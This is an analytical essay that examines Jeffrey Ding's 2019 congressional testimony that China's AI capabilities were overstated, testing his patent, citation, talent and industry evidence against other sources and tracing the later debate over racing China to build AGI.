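# Jeffrey Ding's 2019 testimony that China's AI capabilities were overstated

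## The 2019 hearing and the claim that China would overtake the United States in AI

On 7 June 2019 Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral researcher in international relations at the University of Oxford, testified in Washington before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. At the time, several prominent Americans expected China to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) within about a decade. Ding told the commissioners that China's reputation as an AI superpower about to overtake the United States was hype. He argued that the United States had lasting structural advantages in the quality of its science, in the basic software on which other AI products depend, and in several important subfields.

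Ding thought part of the trouble was the term "AI" itself. People used it for anything from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, so two people comparing AI in China and the United States might be comparing different things. Ding called this the AI abstraction problem. Most of the excitement in 2019 came from deep learning, in which software learns a single task, such as recognising a face or predicting whether a borrower will repay, from a very large number of examples.

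### The Commission and the panel

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000. According to the hearing's web page, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), the Commission's mandate is to investigate how trade and economic relations with China affect American national security, report to Congress every year, and recommend laws and administrative action where it sees a need. The June hearing, the fifth of the 2019 cycle, examined how well China could produce and sell AI, new materials and new energy technologies, and what its military might do with them.

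The ninety-minute AI panel had three witnesses. Ding was China lead at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and wrote ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, with just over 4,000 subscribers at the time. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and had spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI. Elsa Kania studied China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and held posts at CSET and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

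### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Ding's written testimony cited only one work for the view he opposed, *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee. Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, led Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and then Google's Chinese business, and later founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests almost entirely in China. He knew both countries' industries firsthand and had a financial interest in China's.

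Lee argued that some sixty years of AI research had produced one real breakthrough, deep learning, about ten years earlier, and that the field had since moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In his view, discovery rewards a small number of brilliant researchers, most of whom worked in the United States, while implementation rewards firms that adapt a known method to one industry after another, including banks, hospitals, shops and cars. Fortune (2018) quoted Lee describing a global race over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better".

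If Lee was right about that, China's strengths were the ones that mattered, and the greatest of them was data. Deep learning systems generally improve with more examples, and Lee believed that once a company has enough computing power and competent engineers, the quantity of data determines its system's accuracy. *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a talk he gave about the book, includes his estimate of China's advantage. He said a Chinese company might have three to four times as many users as its American counterpart, and each user might generate three to four times as much data, because people in China did nearly everything by phone, from hiring bicycles to paying taxes. Lee rounded the product to a tenfold advantage. Both factors are guesses, though nobody in the debate disputed that China had far more internet users.

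Lee made a similar calculation about people. He said Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among perhaps a thousand "super experts", but China would have more of the top hundred thousand experts and many more of a million junior engineers. He said China also had a helpful government and what he called gladiatorial entrepreneurs, founders hardened in a market where rivals copied freely and fought to win all of it. As an example of the government's help, he described a new city the size of Chicago whose planners had put cars on a lower level and pedestrians on an upper one, so that self-driving vehicles would not hit anyone.

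Lee concluded that China would "soon match or even overtake" the United States in both developing and deploying AI. The NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reports that he went further in one of his talks, saying China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. In a later interview with Project Syndicate, he called China's data, engineers, entrepreneurs and government policy "structural advantages", the phrase Ding had used for the American side.

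At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said that China was already ahead in making money from AI, but that its underlying technology was "still substantially behind". He also said that his premise that there would be no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning "may very well be wrong", and that such a breakthrough would probably favour the United States. He and Ding therefore agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest, but they disagreed about how much the American lead in research would matter from then on.

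Two of the three witnesses had already answered him in print. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed the book for *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. They first disputed the premise that deep learning was a single event. Researchers had laid its foundations decades earlier, they argued, and were still improving it through small and medium-sized innovations, so laboratories doing basic research would keep pulling ahead of firms that only applied the results. They were nearly as doubtful about the value of data. A data set mostly helps with questions about what it records, so knowing which news stories Chinese readers click on does little for a navy. Tencent, which owns WeChat, reportedly struggled even to combine data from its own departments.

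They also objected to Lee's faith in state projects. China had announced a $150 billion semiconductor fund, which analysts, including Kania, had cited as evidence of China's edge. But the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, less than half of what Samsung alone spent on its chip business in 2017. These are good objections to the claim that China's advantages would be decisive, but they don't refute Lee's narrower point that China might get more use out of AI than the country that invented most of it.

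### The AI Development Plan

Lee's readers could find support for his view in the three-stage New Generation AI Development Plan (AIDP), which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries, with a core AI industry producing RMB 150 billion a year, about $23 billion at the exchange rate of the time. By 2025 it was to lead the world in some areas of AI, with a core industry of RMB 400 billion. By 2030 it was to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry of RMB 1 trillion (about $151 billion) and related industries worth ten times as much.

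The plan understandably alarmed foreign readers. A government with a reputation for long-range planning had announced that it meant to lead, and had attached dates and sums of money. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, turned the plan's targets and dates into a forecast, warning that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, surpass the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

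The targets are weak evidence of who is ahead. They concern gross output, the value of what an industry produces, and a country could meet them by selling large numbers of cameras that run on somebody else's software. The boundary of the "core" industry was also vague, because Chinese plans sometimes counted smart vehicles and robots as related industries instead. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published fifteen months before the hearing, Ding (2018) compared the 2020 target with a market researcher's estimate of the industry's size in 2017 and found that it called for tenfold growth in three years. That figure reflects both ambition and, if the estimate was sound, how small the industry was. Ding noted that the State Council might have been working from a different estimate.

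Ding also questioned the idea that China's AI development followed a single master plan. A government plan for 2016 to 2020 had already listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the AIDP appeared. Ministries, local governments, companies and universities were each pursuing their own interests in the name of developing AI. Lee thought the AIDP mattered a great deal but described it similarly. As far as he knew, the State Council had attached no money to it, but it set a tone. Banks that had read it became more willing to buy AI software, and the start-ups he funded sold more.

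### Ding's 2018 index

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* also introduced the AI Potential Index, Ding's first attempt to compare the two countries in numbers. He divided AI development into four drivers: hardware (chips above all), data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI industry. For each driver, he chose proxy measures and calculated each country's share of the world total. The resulting score, from 0 to 100, approximates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities. China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China trailing in every driver except data.

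Ding used the index to test the argument from data six months before Lee's book came out. He calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other three drivers for China to draw level with the United States. This means that China's deficits in those three drivers added up to more than four times its lead in data, because the weighted scores are equal when the lead, multiplied by the relative weight on data, equals the sum of the deficits. Someone who agrees with Lee that data becomes decisive past a certain threshold could accept that weighting and still expect China to win. But the calculation shows that having more data is not obviously enough.

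Ding called the index a first cut and warned against reading much into the exact figures. He could use only quantities with reliable numbers for both countries, and those are not always the most important. The policy section of his 2019 testimony draws on the report, but the section on capabilities gives no overall score. It compares research, layers of the industry and subfields separately, which fits his complaint that "AI" lumps too much together.

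### Intending to lead and being able to

The hearing's co-chairs opened with China's plans. Thea Lee, who spoke first, said that continued American technological leadership "is not guaranteed" and that Beijing's systematic, policy-driven efforts posed a significant threat. As an example from AI, she cited China's plan to become the global leader by 2030. Robin Cleveland discussed military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian industry and research to military programmes, whose oversight body President Xi Jinping had personally chaired since 2017. She warned that American universities and companies risked becoming "unwitting partners" in it, since work done with Chinese civilians could end up with the Chinese military. Air Force Times (2019) likewise described the hearing as an inquiry into how China's military might exploit civilian technology.

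In 2019, people often treated evidence of what China wanted to do with AI as evidence of what it could do. This confusion came up in the panel's opening exchange, according to the transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Commissioner James Talent noted that Kania described rapid Chinese progress in military AI while Ding put the United States far ahead, and he asked whether they disagreed. Both said not necessarily. Kania explained that she looked at military projects, many of them new and most of them opaque, and that it was too early to judge their results. Toner then said that Ding studied current capabilities while Kania studied intentions and hopes, and that the available indicators suggested China had "not yet had significant success".

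Kania did not go quite that far. She pointed to hypersonic weapons and the PLA's use of machine learning on satellite imagery as real results. But she was less impressed by military-civil fusion than the co-chairs were. She said the system was "not seamless yet" and took Xi's personal role as a sign of how much inertia he had to overcome. When two commissioners pressed her for a source for her statement that the PLA aimed to surpass the American military, she cited remarks by Xi and a PLA textbook in which the United States was the implied rival.

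The two claims are connected, since a government that wants something badly enough may eventually acquire the means. Kania thought that China could have a major advantage in talent in ten or twenty years. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler reminded the panel that Washington had a poor record of estimating how long China would take to achieve anything, and had misjudged the speed of its military modernisation. His point bears more on Ding's thesis than on Kania's. Ding's claim was about ability, but by calling the American advantages structural he also predicted that they would last. Figures on the state of AI in 2019 could support that prediction only indirectly.

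## The evidence Ding gave and how strong it was

### Splitting up "AI"

The AI abstraction problem is about measurement. When "AI" has no fixed meaning, an analyst can call almost any technology-related number a measure of AI and use it to rank two countries. Ding's example was a 2018 white paper from a House subcommittee, which argued that China's fast-growing investment in AI threatened American leadership. According to Ding's written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the white paper's only evidence was China's spending on research and development (R&D) of every kind, which would include drugs and steel.

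Ding compared China and the United States separately on the inputs and outputs of research, on the foundation, technology and application layers of the industry, and on subfields such as computer vision and language processing. Each comparison relies on a proxy measure, and Ding's measures vary a good deal in quality.

### Patents and papers

China led on quantity. Its patent office had received more first filings in AI than any other since 2014, and its researchers had published more AI papers than Americans since 2006. Ding argued that these leads meant little once quality was considered. He compared patent families, each of which covers all the applications filed in different countries for one invention. The American office ranked first for highly cited families, and the Chinese office ranked fifth. Only 4% of filings first made in China were later extended to another country, compared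 with 32% of those first made in the United States. Filing abroad costs money, so people tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable there. Ding also cited an econometric study that found subsidies had inflated China's patent counts by more than 20%.

Ding's main source was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's patent agency. WIPO (2019) compared only five patent offices on citations, so China's fifth place was last, but the gap was still large. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, which the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published two months after the hearing, lists 28,031 highly cited patent families for the American office and 691 for the Chinese one.

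But a family counted as highly cited only if at least 20 later patents cited it, and that takes years. China passed the United States in first filings only in 2014, so a large share of its patents were too young to qualify. The forty-to-one ratio therefore describes inventions from earlier decades better than those of 2019. WIPO itself raised this timing problem, and added that Chinese applicants might simply care more about their home market. The Center for Data Innovation found a much smaller American lead, 1,863 to 1,085, in applications first filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets applicants seek protection in many countries at once.

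Ding said that Chinese papers published in 2016 drew 15% fewer citations than the world average, while American papers drew 83% more. The American figure matches his source, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), but the Chinese figure looks like a mistake. The report sets the world average at 1 and explains the scale with an example in which a score of 0.85 means 15% fewer citations than average. It doesn't give 0.85 as China's score. The Center for Data Innovation puts China at 0.94 for 2016, or 6% below average.

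The error is small compared with the American score of 1.83. The trend weakens Ding's case more, because China's score had risen from 0.59 in 2009 while the American score had barely changed. Even so, at its 2012 to 2016 rate of growth, China would have needed roughly another fifteen years to match the American average.

Average citation scores also don't reflect how many papers a country publishes. China published 15,199 AI papers in 2017 and the United States 10,287. Weighting those totals by each country's 2016 citation score gives China about three quarters of the American figure, so China was behind, but not overwhelmingly. At the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, Shoham and colleagues counted 268 accepted papers from the United States and 265 from China, though China had submitted more.

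The evidence hardest to reconcile with Ding's testimony was already public when he gave it. Early in 2019, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni ranked each year's AI papers by citations and compared countries' shares of the top ones. In 2018 the United States had 29% of the most-cited tenth and China had 26.5%. Using trend lines fitted to the previous five years, they projected that China would catch up in 2020 for the top tenth and in 2025 for the top hundredth. Cady and Etzioni called raw citation counts a noisy measure, and they had not yet checked whether authors favour their compatriots when citing. They also found the United States firmly ahead in best-paper awards. But Ding had said China trailed significantly in quality, and their citation-based measure of quality showed the two countries nearly level.

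### Research spending

Government budgets provided little evidence for Ding's argument. China's industry ministry planned to spend $950 million a year on AI projects, and the American government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Ding thought corporate spending was most likely much larger than both, so he looked at the twenty software and computer services companies with the largest R&D budgets in 2018. Twelve were American and three were Chinese. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent the most, at nearly $15 billion.

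Ding acknowledges in a footnote that these are total R&D budgets. He had just criticised the House white paper for a worse version of the same problem, using national R&D spending as a stand-in for AI spending. A software company's R&D budget is a closer measure, but it still covers much besides AI. His conclusion probably still holds because the gap is so wide. The Center for Data Innovation looked at the software companies among the world's 2,500 largest R&D spenders and found that American firms spent $77 billion and Chinese firms $12 billion. Chinese firms would have had to devote more than six times as large a share of their budgets to AI to match the American firms' AI spending.

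### Counting people

Ding's evidence on talent best shows how much an answer can depend on definitions. He separated AI practitioners, who can apply existing AI packages to a problem, from AI experts, who do fundamental research or can lead a project from start to finish. He said China was second only to the United States in practitioners but far behind in experts. He relied on counts by the Chinese company Tencent, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Element AI, a Canadian company. The table compares their figures with others from the same period.

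| Who qualifies | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and industry practitioners (Tencent) | 39,200 | 78,700 | 50% |
| Anyone with an AI paper or patent, 2007 to 2017 | 18,232 | 28,536 | 64% |
| Authors at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018 (Element AI) | 2,525 | 10,295 | 25% |
| Researchers in the world's top tenth by h-index | 977 | 5,158 | 19% |
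| PhD holders with AI skills on LinkedIn (Element AI) | 413 | 9,010 | 5% |

The h-index is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The two rows without a name come from the Center for Data Innovation. They fit the Tsinghua figures Ding reported, which put China's talent pool at about 65% of the American one and ranked China sixth for top talent. Ding treated the 65% as a comparison of practitioners, but it compares researchers of all abilities, since a person needed a paper or a patent to be counted.

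Ding's figure for experts, 2% of the world's total in China against 41% in the United States, is the weakest of the set. According to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*, Element AI searched LinkedIn for people with a doctorate whose profiles mentioned AI, specific concepts such as deep learning, and tools such as the programming language Python. This search missed researchers in China who had no LinkedIn profile. The Indian publication FactorDaily reported the resulting head counts and Element AI's warning that biases in the data might skew them. When Element AI counted conference authors instead, China's count relative to the American count was five times higher.

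The studies put China anywhere from a twentieth of the American level to half of it. CSET, Toner's and Kania's research centre, has since observed that there is "no commonly accepted way to define an 'AI expert'". Every row of the table puts the United States ahead, which supports Ding's ranking. But the table can't settle his disagreement with Kai-Fu Lee, because someone who shares Lee's faith in ordinary engineers will rely on the top rows and ignore the bottom ones.

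### Layers of the industry

Ding granted that China's growth in start-ups and finished products was impressive. Chinese AI start-ups received 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, and American ones received 38%. He could have conceded less, because Chinese start-ups raised more than American ones in 2017 but not in 2016 or 2018, according to the Center for Data Innovation. In 2018 they raised about half as much, $5.4 billion against $10.7 billion.

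Ding thought most assessments overlooked the foundation layer, and he measured it by open-source software, the freely available code on which developers build AI systems. The main developers of 66% of this software were based in the United States, and those of 13% were based in China. The figures come from a Chinese government white paper to which Baidu and Huawei contributed. They don't measure how widely people used each piece of software, but Toner's testimony supported Ding on that point. She told the commissioners that TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, from Facebook, were by far the most widely used platforms for developing AI.

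A Chinese start-up could download TensorFlow as easily as a Californian one. Ding argued that a country still gains from software it gives away, because the companies behind it attract talented people, influence technical standards and draw customers to their other products. Toner added that this benefit grows with the number of users, and that a rival can't take it as it could a formula for rocket fuel. This argument comes closest in the hearing to explaining why an American lead might last. However, it concerns Google's and Facebook's position and doesn't show that Chinese companies would build worse products on the same code. Kania also pointed out that the Chinese government had begun launching its own open platforms.

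### Subfields

Ding said China led in facial recognition, citing 900 Chinese patents in 2017 and fewer than 150 American ones. Many of the Chinese patents belonged to start-ups such as SenseTime and Megvii. At the hearing he linked this lead to China's more expansive surveillance and to data-sharing between its Ministry of Public Security and companies. He also said Chinese firms had an edge in processing the Chinese language because they were closer to the users. He considered the United States ahead in self-driving vehicles, many business uses of AI, and military systems. As evidence of the military lead, he cited over 700 American patents from 2003 to 2015 whose abstracts contained "autonomous" or "unmanned", compared with fewer than 100 Chinese ones.

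These are raw patent counts, which Ding had told the commissioners a few pages earlier not to trust. Applying his own correction for a 20% subsidy effect cuts China's 900 facial recognition patents to 750, still five times the American number. If instead we count only patents extended abroad, and his general rates of 4% for China and 32% for the United States hold in this subfield, China has about 36 and the United States at most 48, which eliminates China's lead. Facial recognition may differ from the rest of AI, so neither result should be taken as the true position. But if Ding uses the extension rate to discount China's overall lead, he should also apply it when he reports a subfield.

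The military count ends in 2015, two years before China's AI Development Plan, and it combines thirteen years into one total, so it gives little indication of the most recent ones. "Unmanned" also covers aircraft flown by remote control, while descriptions of software that searches satellite images for targets might contain neither keyword. Ding asserted a sizeable American lead in self-driving vehicles but gave no figure.

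### Chinese policy and the "national team"

None of these figures can show that the American lead was structural, meaning that it came from better institutions rather than an earlier start. Some of the evidence suggests that China started late. The Center for Data Innovation reported that 25% of China's AI researchers had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half of America's. Ding therefore needed other evidence that the gap would last, and he found some in how Chinese policy worked in practice.

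Ding expected Chinese state investment in technology to deliver less than promised. For example, he, Zwetsloot and Toner had already found that the state semiconductor fund had invested only a small part of the sum announced. Local governments had duplicated one another's projects, and money for the state's scientific "megaprojects", its largest research programmes, had gone to other purposes. These are good reasons to discount announcements but weaker reasons to expect stagnation, because Chinese research had improved for years under the same wasteful system. Cady and Etzioni traced the surge in Chinese AI papers back to about 2001, well before most of the plans that worried Washington.

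Ding also described the "national team", the companies that China's Ministry of Science and Technology had chosen to lead in particular areas. The ministry chose Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging, iFlytek for speech and SenseTime for computer vision. A place on the team showed that the government favoured a company, but not that the company was winning, and Ding thought American firms were well ahead in self-driving vehicles. Commissioner Roy Kamphausen worried that Google and its peers were global companies and not national champions in the Chinese sense. Toner replied that it was no accident such companies had grown up in the United States, and that many of them did work with its government.

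### Challenges at the hearing

In the opening exchange with Commissioner Talent, Kania raised doubts about the military patent evidence. She said that patents and publications might not readily reflect military research, and that China was less transparent about such work than the United States. According to the transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding deferred to her knowledge of the Chinese military but defended having a metric. He said that anyone can list achievements and aims on both sides, and that he wanted something that allowed a comparison. The patent count came from an unpublished dissertation by Jon Schmid, who had argued that even when a weapon is too secret to patent, its makers often patent the components.

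That answers the objection that military work in general is secret, but it doesn't quite answer Kania's objection that China hides more. If Chinese producers patent fewer of their components than American ones do, the seven-to-one ratio overstates the American lead by an unknown amount. Ding also argued, without relying on patents, that American forces had used drones in the field and had the data from doing so. Talent then asked whether he meant that nobody need worry about Chinese weapons research. Ding said no, it was "obviously, a big deal for the military", but knowing where the two countries stood would help Washington decide how hastily to act.

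Kamphausen said he wanted to be persuaded, but he had heard the arguments about patent quality and wondered whether Ding was doing "special pleading" for the West. He asked what Chinese scholars said in response. Ding thanked him for the chance to argue against himself and replied that much of his work was translating Chinese texts, many of which said China was behind. He gave the open-source figures as an example. He added that Chinese analysis tended to play down China's advantages.

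This is a good reply up to a point. The Chinese sources were writing for Chinese readers, so they were unlikely to invent weaknesses to please a foreign commission. But they had their own reasons to stress weakness. The open-source white paper called the field one "that must be fought for", as one might to persuade a government to spend more on it. American agencies stress Chinese strengths for the same reason. Ding's reply shows that he didn't choose only Western sources, but not whether the Chinese ones exaggerated.

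### A contemporary check

The Center for Data Innovation reached much the same result as Ding in its August ranking. It gave the United States 44.2 points out of 100, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. The United States led in talent, research, development (mainly start-ups, funding and patents) and hardware, while China led in adoption and data. This agreement is weaker support for Ding's view than it seems, because the think tank used many of the same sources, including WIPO's data on patents, Element AI's data on experts and the same budget figures for both governments. The think tank also differed from Ding on the trend, warning that the order could change because China was progressing faster.

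Its most useful addition is hardware. Ding had included hardware in his 2018 index, but the capabilities section of his testimony does not compare the two countries' computing power, although deep learning needs a great deal of it. A comparison would have strengthened his case. Five of the ten semiconductor companies that spent the most on R&D were American and none was Chinese, and 55 American firms were designing AI chips, compared with 26 Chinese firms. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 116, but the American machines had more computing power in total, and Intel had made the processors in 96% of the 500.

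The think tank gave China 11.6 points for data and the United States 8.1. Ding's testimony had no separate comparison of data either, though he told Commissioner Michael Wessel that China's advantage might fade if companies could generate data instead of collecting it. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had already simulated millions of miles of driving.

The two assessments conflict most over adoption. Ding said the United States had a "decisive advantage" in many business applications, citing its corporate culture and more standardised data. In the surveys that the Center for Data Innovation used, 32% of Chinese firms and 22% of American firms said they were adopting AI, while 53% of Chinese firms and 29% of American firms said they were running pilots. Firms may call almost anything AI, so the abstraction problem applies to these surveys too. Still, the think tank gave China 7.7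 of the 10 points for adoption and the United States 1. If it had made adoption worth about 24 points and reduced the other categories in proportion, the two countries would have tied.

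## Whether the finding counts against treating AI as a race with China

Ding used his finding to argue for caution. In his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he called keeping the status quo "a defensible policy option". If the United States was ahead for reasons likely to last, it would lose little by taking its time and might do serious damage by rushing. By rushing, he mostly meant industrial policy, in which a government picks technologies to support or protect. He told the commissioners that such policy often backfires, and that nobody knew in advance what harm it might do in AI.

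### The three recommendations

Ding wanted Congress to start by finding out where the United States stood. He proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. An office like that could have caught the House white paper's mistake about research spending. Commissioner Thea Lee thought funding such work was really important, but her reason had little to do with Ding's finding. She said the United States had long underinvested in it and should correct that regardless of what China was doing.

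He also wanted Washington to focus on building American strengths rather than on stopping Chinese investment. His example was the "valley of death", the stage at which promising research fails to become a widely used product. When Commissioner Andreas Borgeas asked for more detail, Ding suggested a Defense Department loan programme for risky start-ups with large potential returns, modelled on the Department of Energy's efforts. He also suggested that companies, universities and hospitals share research and data analysis, for example in the search for drugs for brain disorders.

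Some restrictions on China, however, have little to do with keeping the American lead. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler asked Toner whether she would bar American investment in companies that helped the Chinese government watch and oppress people in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. She first said she didn't know enough to give a clear answer, then said such a ban should probably top the list of responses.

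Ding's remaining recommendation concerned accidents. He said that the wish to maintain supremacy over China often drove American policy, but he did not think it should be the only goal. He drew on *Technology Roulette* (2018), in which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, warned that militaries competing for superior technology would increasingly lose control of it. Complex systems break down, and they interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Even a country with the best technology can suffer both kinds of failure, including failures that begin in another country. Ding had expressed a similar worry in 2018, in a review he wrote with Zwetsloot and Toner of Kai-Fu Lee's book. Its subtitle referred to "the Dangers of Zero-Sum Thinking", the assumption that one country's gain must be the other's loss.

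Ding did not reject competition, though. He told the commissioners that reducing accidents would make American AI development more sustainable and help the United States keep its advantage. A commissioner who cared only about beating China could have accepted that argument.

Only one of Ding's recommendations, the warning against haste, depends on the United States being ahead. A country in second place would also need to measure technology well, turn research into products and avoid accidents. His other recommendations could therefore be sound even if his comparison of the two countries was wrong.

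Ding's optimism also depended partly on his recommendations. In his reply to Kamphausen, he had given two arguments against his own position. The first was that new technologies give latecomers an opening, as when the lead in chips passed from Intel to ARM and then to Nvidia. Chips customised for AI might provide another. The second was that he might be paying too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. He thought the United States might keep inventing the most while China put the inventions to use faster.

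Ding was more hopeful about the United States because he expected it to prevent accidents that would damage trust in AI and to get promising ideas across the "valley of death" between research and commercial use. He also thought American firms benefited from being clustered together. But he had just asked Congress to act on the first two, so his forecast partly assumed that it would take his advice. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the status quo was good enough.

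### Sputnik

Commissioner Michael McDevitt asked whether the American response to Sputnik held any lessons. The Soviet Union had shocked Americans in 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. People had begun to call China's progress in AI another Sputnik moment, usually meaning that the United States should take the challenge seriously and spend more.

Citing the historian Walter McDougall, Ding said that the United States might have overestimated Soviet technology. By some accounts it could have launched a satellite first, and its system of innovation proved stronger over the following decades. He also said that the American response to the Soviet satellite may have increased the risk of miscalculation and war. If so, a false belief about who was ahead caused harm that a careful comparison might have prevented.

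But the same response produced the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the forerunner of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ding acknowledged this, and elsewhere in his testimony he counted DARPA among America's advantages. One of its competitions had set off much of the interest in self-driving vehicles. An exaggerated fear of the Soviet Union led to an institution that served the country well for sixty years, so someone who wanted more research funding in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that a little exaggeration does no harm.

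Accuracy matters more where weapons are involved. Kania told the panel that the American and Chinese militaries both tend to assume the worst and overestimate each other. AI makes this worse because it mostly improves existing weapons, so outsiders have trouble seeing how much better they have become. She warned that this uncertainty could, at worst, drive an arms race.

Kania also said that China had arguably had more of a Sputnik moment than the United States. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and Chinese military thinkers began to write about how AI might aid command decisions. DeepMind hadn't meant to alarm the PLA, but a leader can prompt a rival's effort just by succeeding in public. Ding's advice to proceed deliberately doesn't remove that risk.

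### Reasons for a leader to hurry

Commissioner James Talent worried more that China would take American inventions than that it would out-invent the United States. He said Beijing had a definite plan to take them, and that theft would give China the technology without the cost of developing it. But he also regarded openness as one of America's great strengths and recognised that badly aimed controls could shut down American research.

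Toner shared his concern but answered with her point that a rival can't simply take the benefits of a software platform. She later told Commissioner Kenneth Lewis that researchers published almost all the interesting advances in AI online, so a Chinese student in the United States might learn little that they couldn't have read at home. Sensitive applications such as weapons were an exception, but they were a very small part of the field. Meanwhile, Chinese researchers in the United States were contributing to American firms and universities instead of working in China.

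This is a persuasive argument for admitting students, but it also shows that little of an AI lead consists of secrets. If China can read the research, the American advantage has to come from people, computing power, platforms and the skill to use them. Commissioner Michael Wessel said that much of the value in AI lay in data sets and algorithms on somebody's computer, and that poor cybersecurity had left the country with an "almost open lock box". All three witnesses agreed that cybersecurity mattered, and Toner said that the United States could hardly invest enough in it.

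Talent's worry about theft supports better security more than it supports racing. Theft is a good reason to doubt that a lead will last, but if a rival can copy each advance soon after it appears, faster research also gives the rival more to copy.

Fiedler's warning that Washington had misjudged how fast China could modernise its military is a bigger problem for Ding. Kania gave it some support, saying that when she began studying Chinese military innovation, most specialists deeply doubted that China could innovate at all, but by 2019 the PLA was making notable progress. Sputnik is an example of an overestimate and Chinese modernisation of an underestimate, so the two cases don't show which way American estimates generally go wrong. They do suggest that a policy should still work if the estimate behind it is wrong.

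Thea Lee asked the panel whether the country might one day find that it was too late. Kania said she would watch talent for warning signs. Toner doubted there would be a clear turning point. She expected AI to change society and warfare as earlier software had, through continual investment, and thought the Pentagon's most important AI problem was how it bought software and managed its data. Ding distinguished sudden jumps in research, as when deep neural networks greatly improved image recognition, from the slower arrival of economic effects. He said the steam engine took about eighty years to show its full effects, and electricity took about forty to come into widespread use.

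If AI follows the same course as the steam engine, the leader will lose very little by spending a few years on careful policy. But AI, unlike the steam engine, could speed up its own development, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI systems that do research and engineering would help to build better ones, which would do the same in turn. A lead of a few months might then become decisive, and some writers have argued that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world.

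That is the best reason for a leading country to race, and it doesn't depend on China being close behind. Rendall and colleagues also report grounds for doubt. New ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and the political scientist James Fearon has argued that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

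Someone can believe the United States leads in AI and still treat it as a race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying both "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. Trump accepts Ding's premise that the United States is ahead but draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

### What the Commission concluded

In its annual report of November 2019, the Commission reached a less reassuring conclusion than Ding's, that China could commercialise new technology faster than the United States. Ding had raised a similar argument about diffusion against his own position, and it could be true even if American research remained far ahead. Testing it requires evidence about adoption rather than citation counts or open-source software, and the surveys of 2019 put China ahead on adoption.

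By 2024 the Commission was recommending a race. Its annual report, released on 19 November, contained 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across all areas of thought. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the comparison implies a single goal, heavy government spending and an enemy who might reach it first.

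The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by emerging technology. Ding might have seen this as a larger version of his abstraction problem. A country can be ahead in batteries and behind in AI, so a tie across many technologies does not show how close China was to the United States in AI, let alone in AGI.

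The proposal was in line with political opinion in Washington. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners a few months later, reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little intention in Congress or the Trump administration to regulate the AI industry. Ding, by contrast, had asked for less emphasis on supremacy and more on preventing accidents.

Ding and the 2024 Commission disagree partly about what AI is. Ding described an industry with many products, in which a country could lead in some areas and trail in others. The Commission's recommendation was about one very powerful kind of system that somebody would build first. Facial recognition patents and head counts of engineers are weak evidence of who would build it first, so Ding's figures could not have refuted the case for an AGI programme even if they had been up to date.

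### What Ding's evidence can settle

Ding's evidence bears directly only on who was ahead in 2019. Whether the United States should race also depends on whether the gap is closing, whether China is pursuing the same goal, and whether racing would be wise even if it is. People often treat these questions as one, and "China is catching up" can sound like a complete argument for a crash programme.

Ding gave less evidence on whether the gap was closing. Most of his figures described a single point in time, so they could only loosely support his reasons for expecting the US lead to last, which were judgements about the future.

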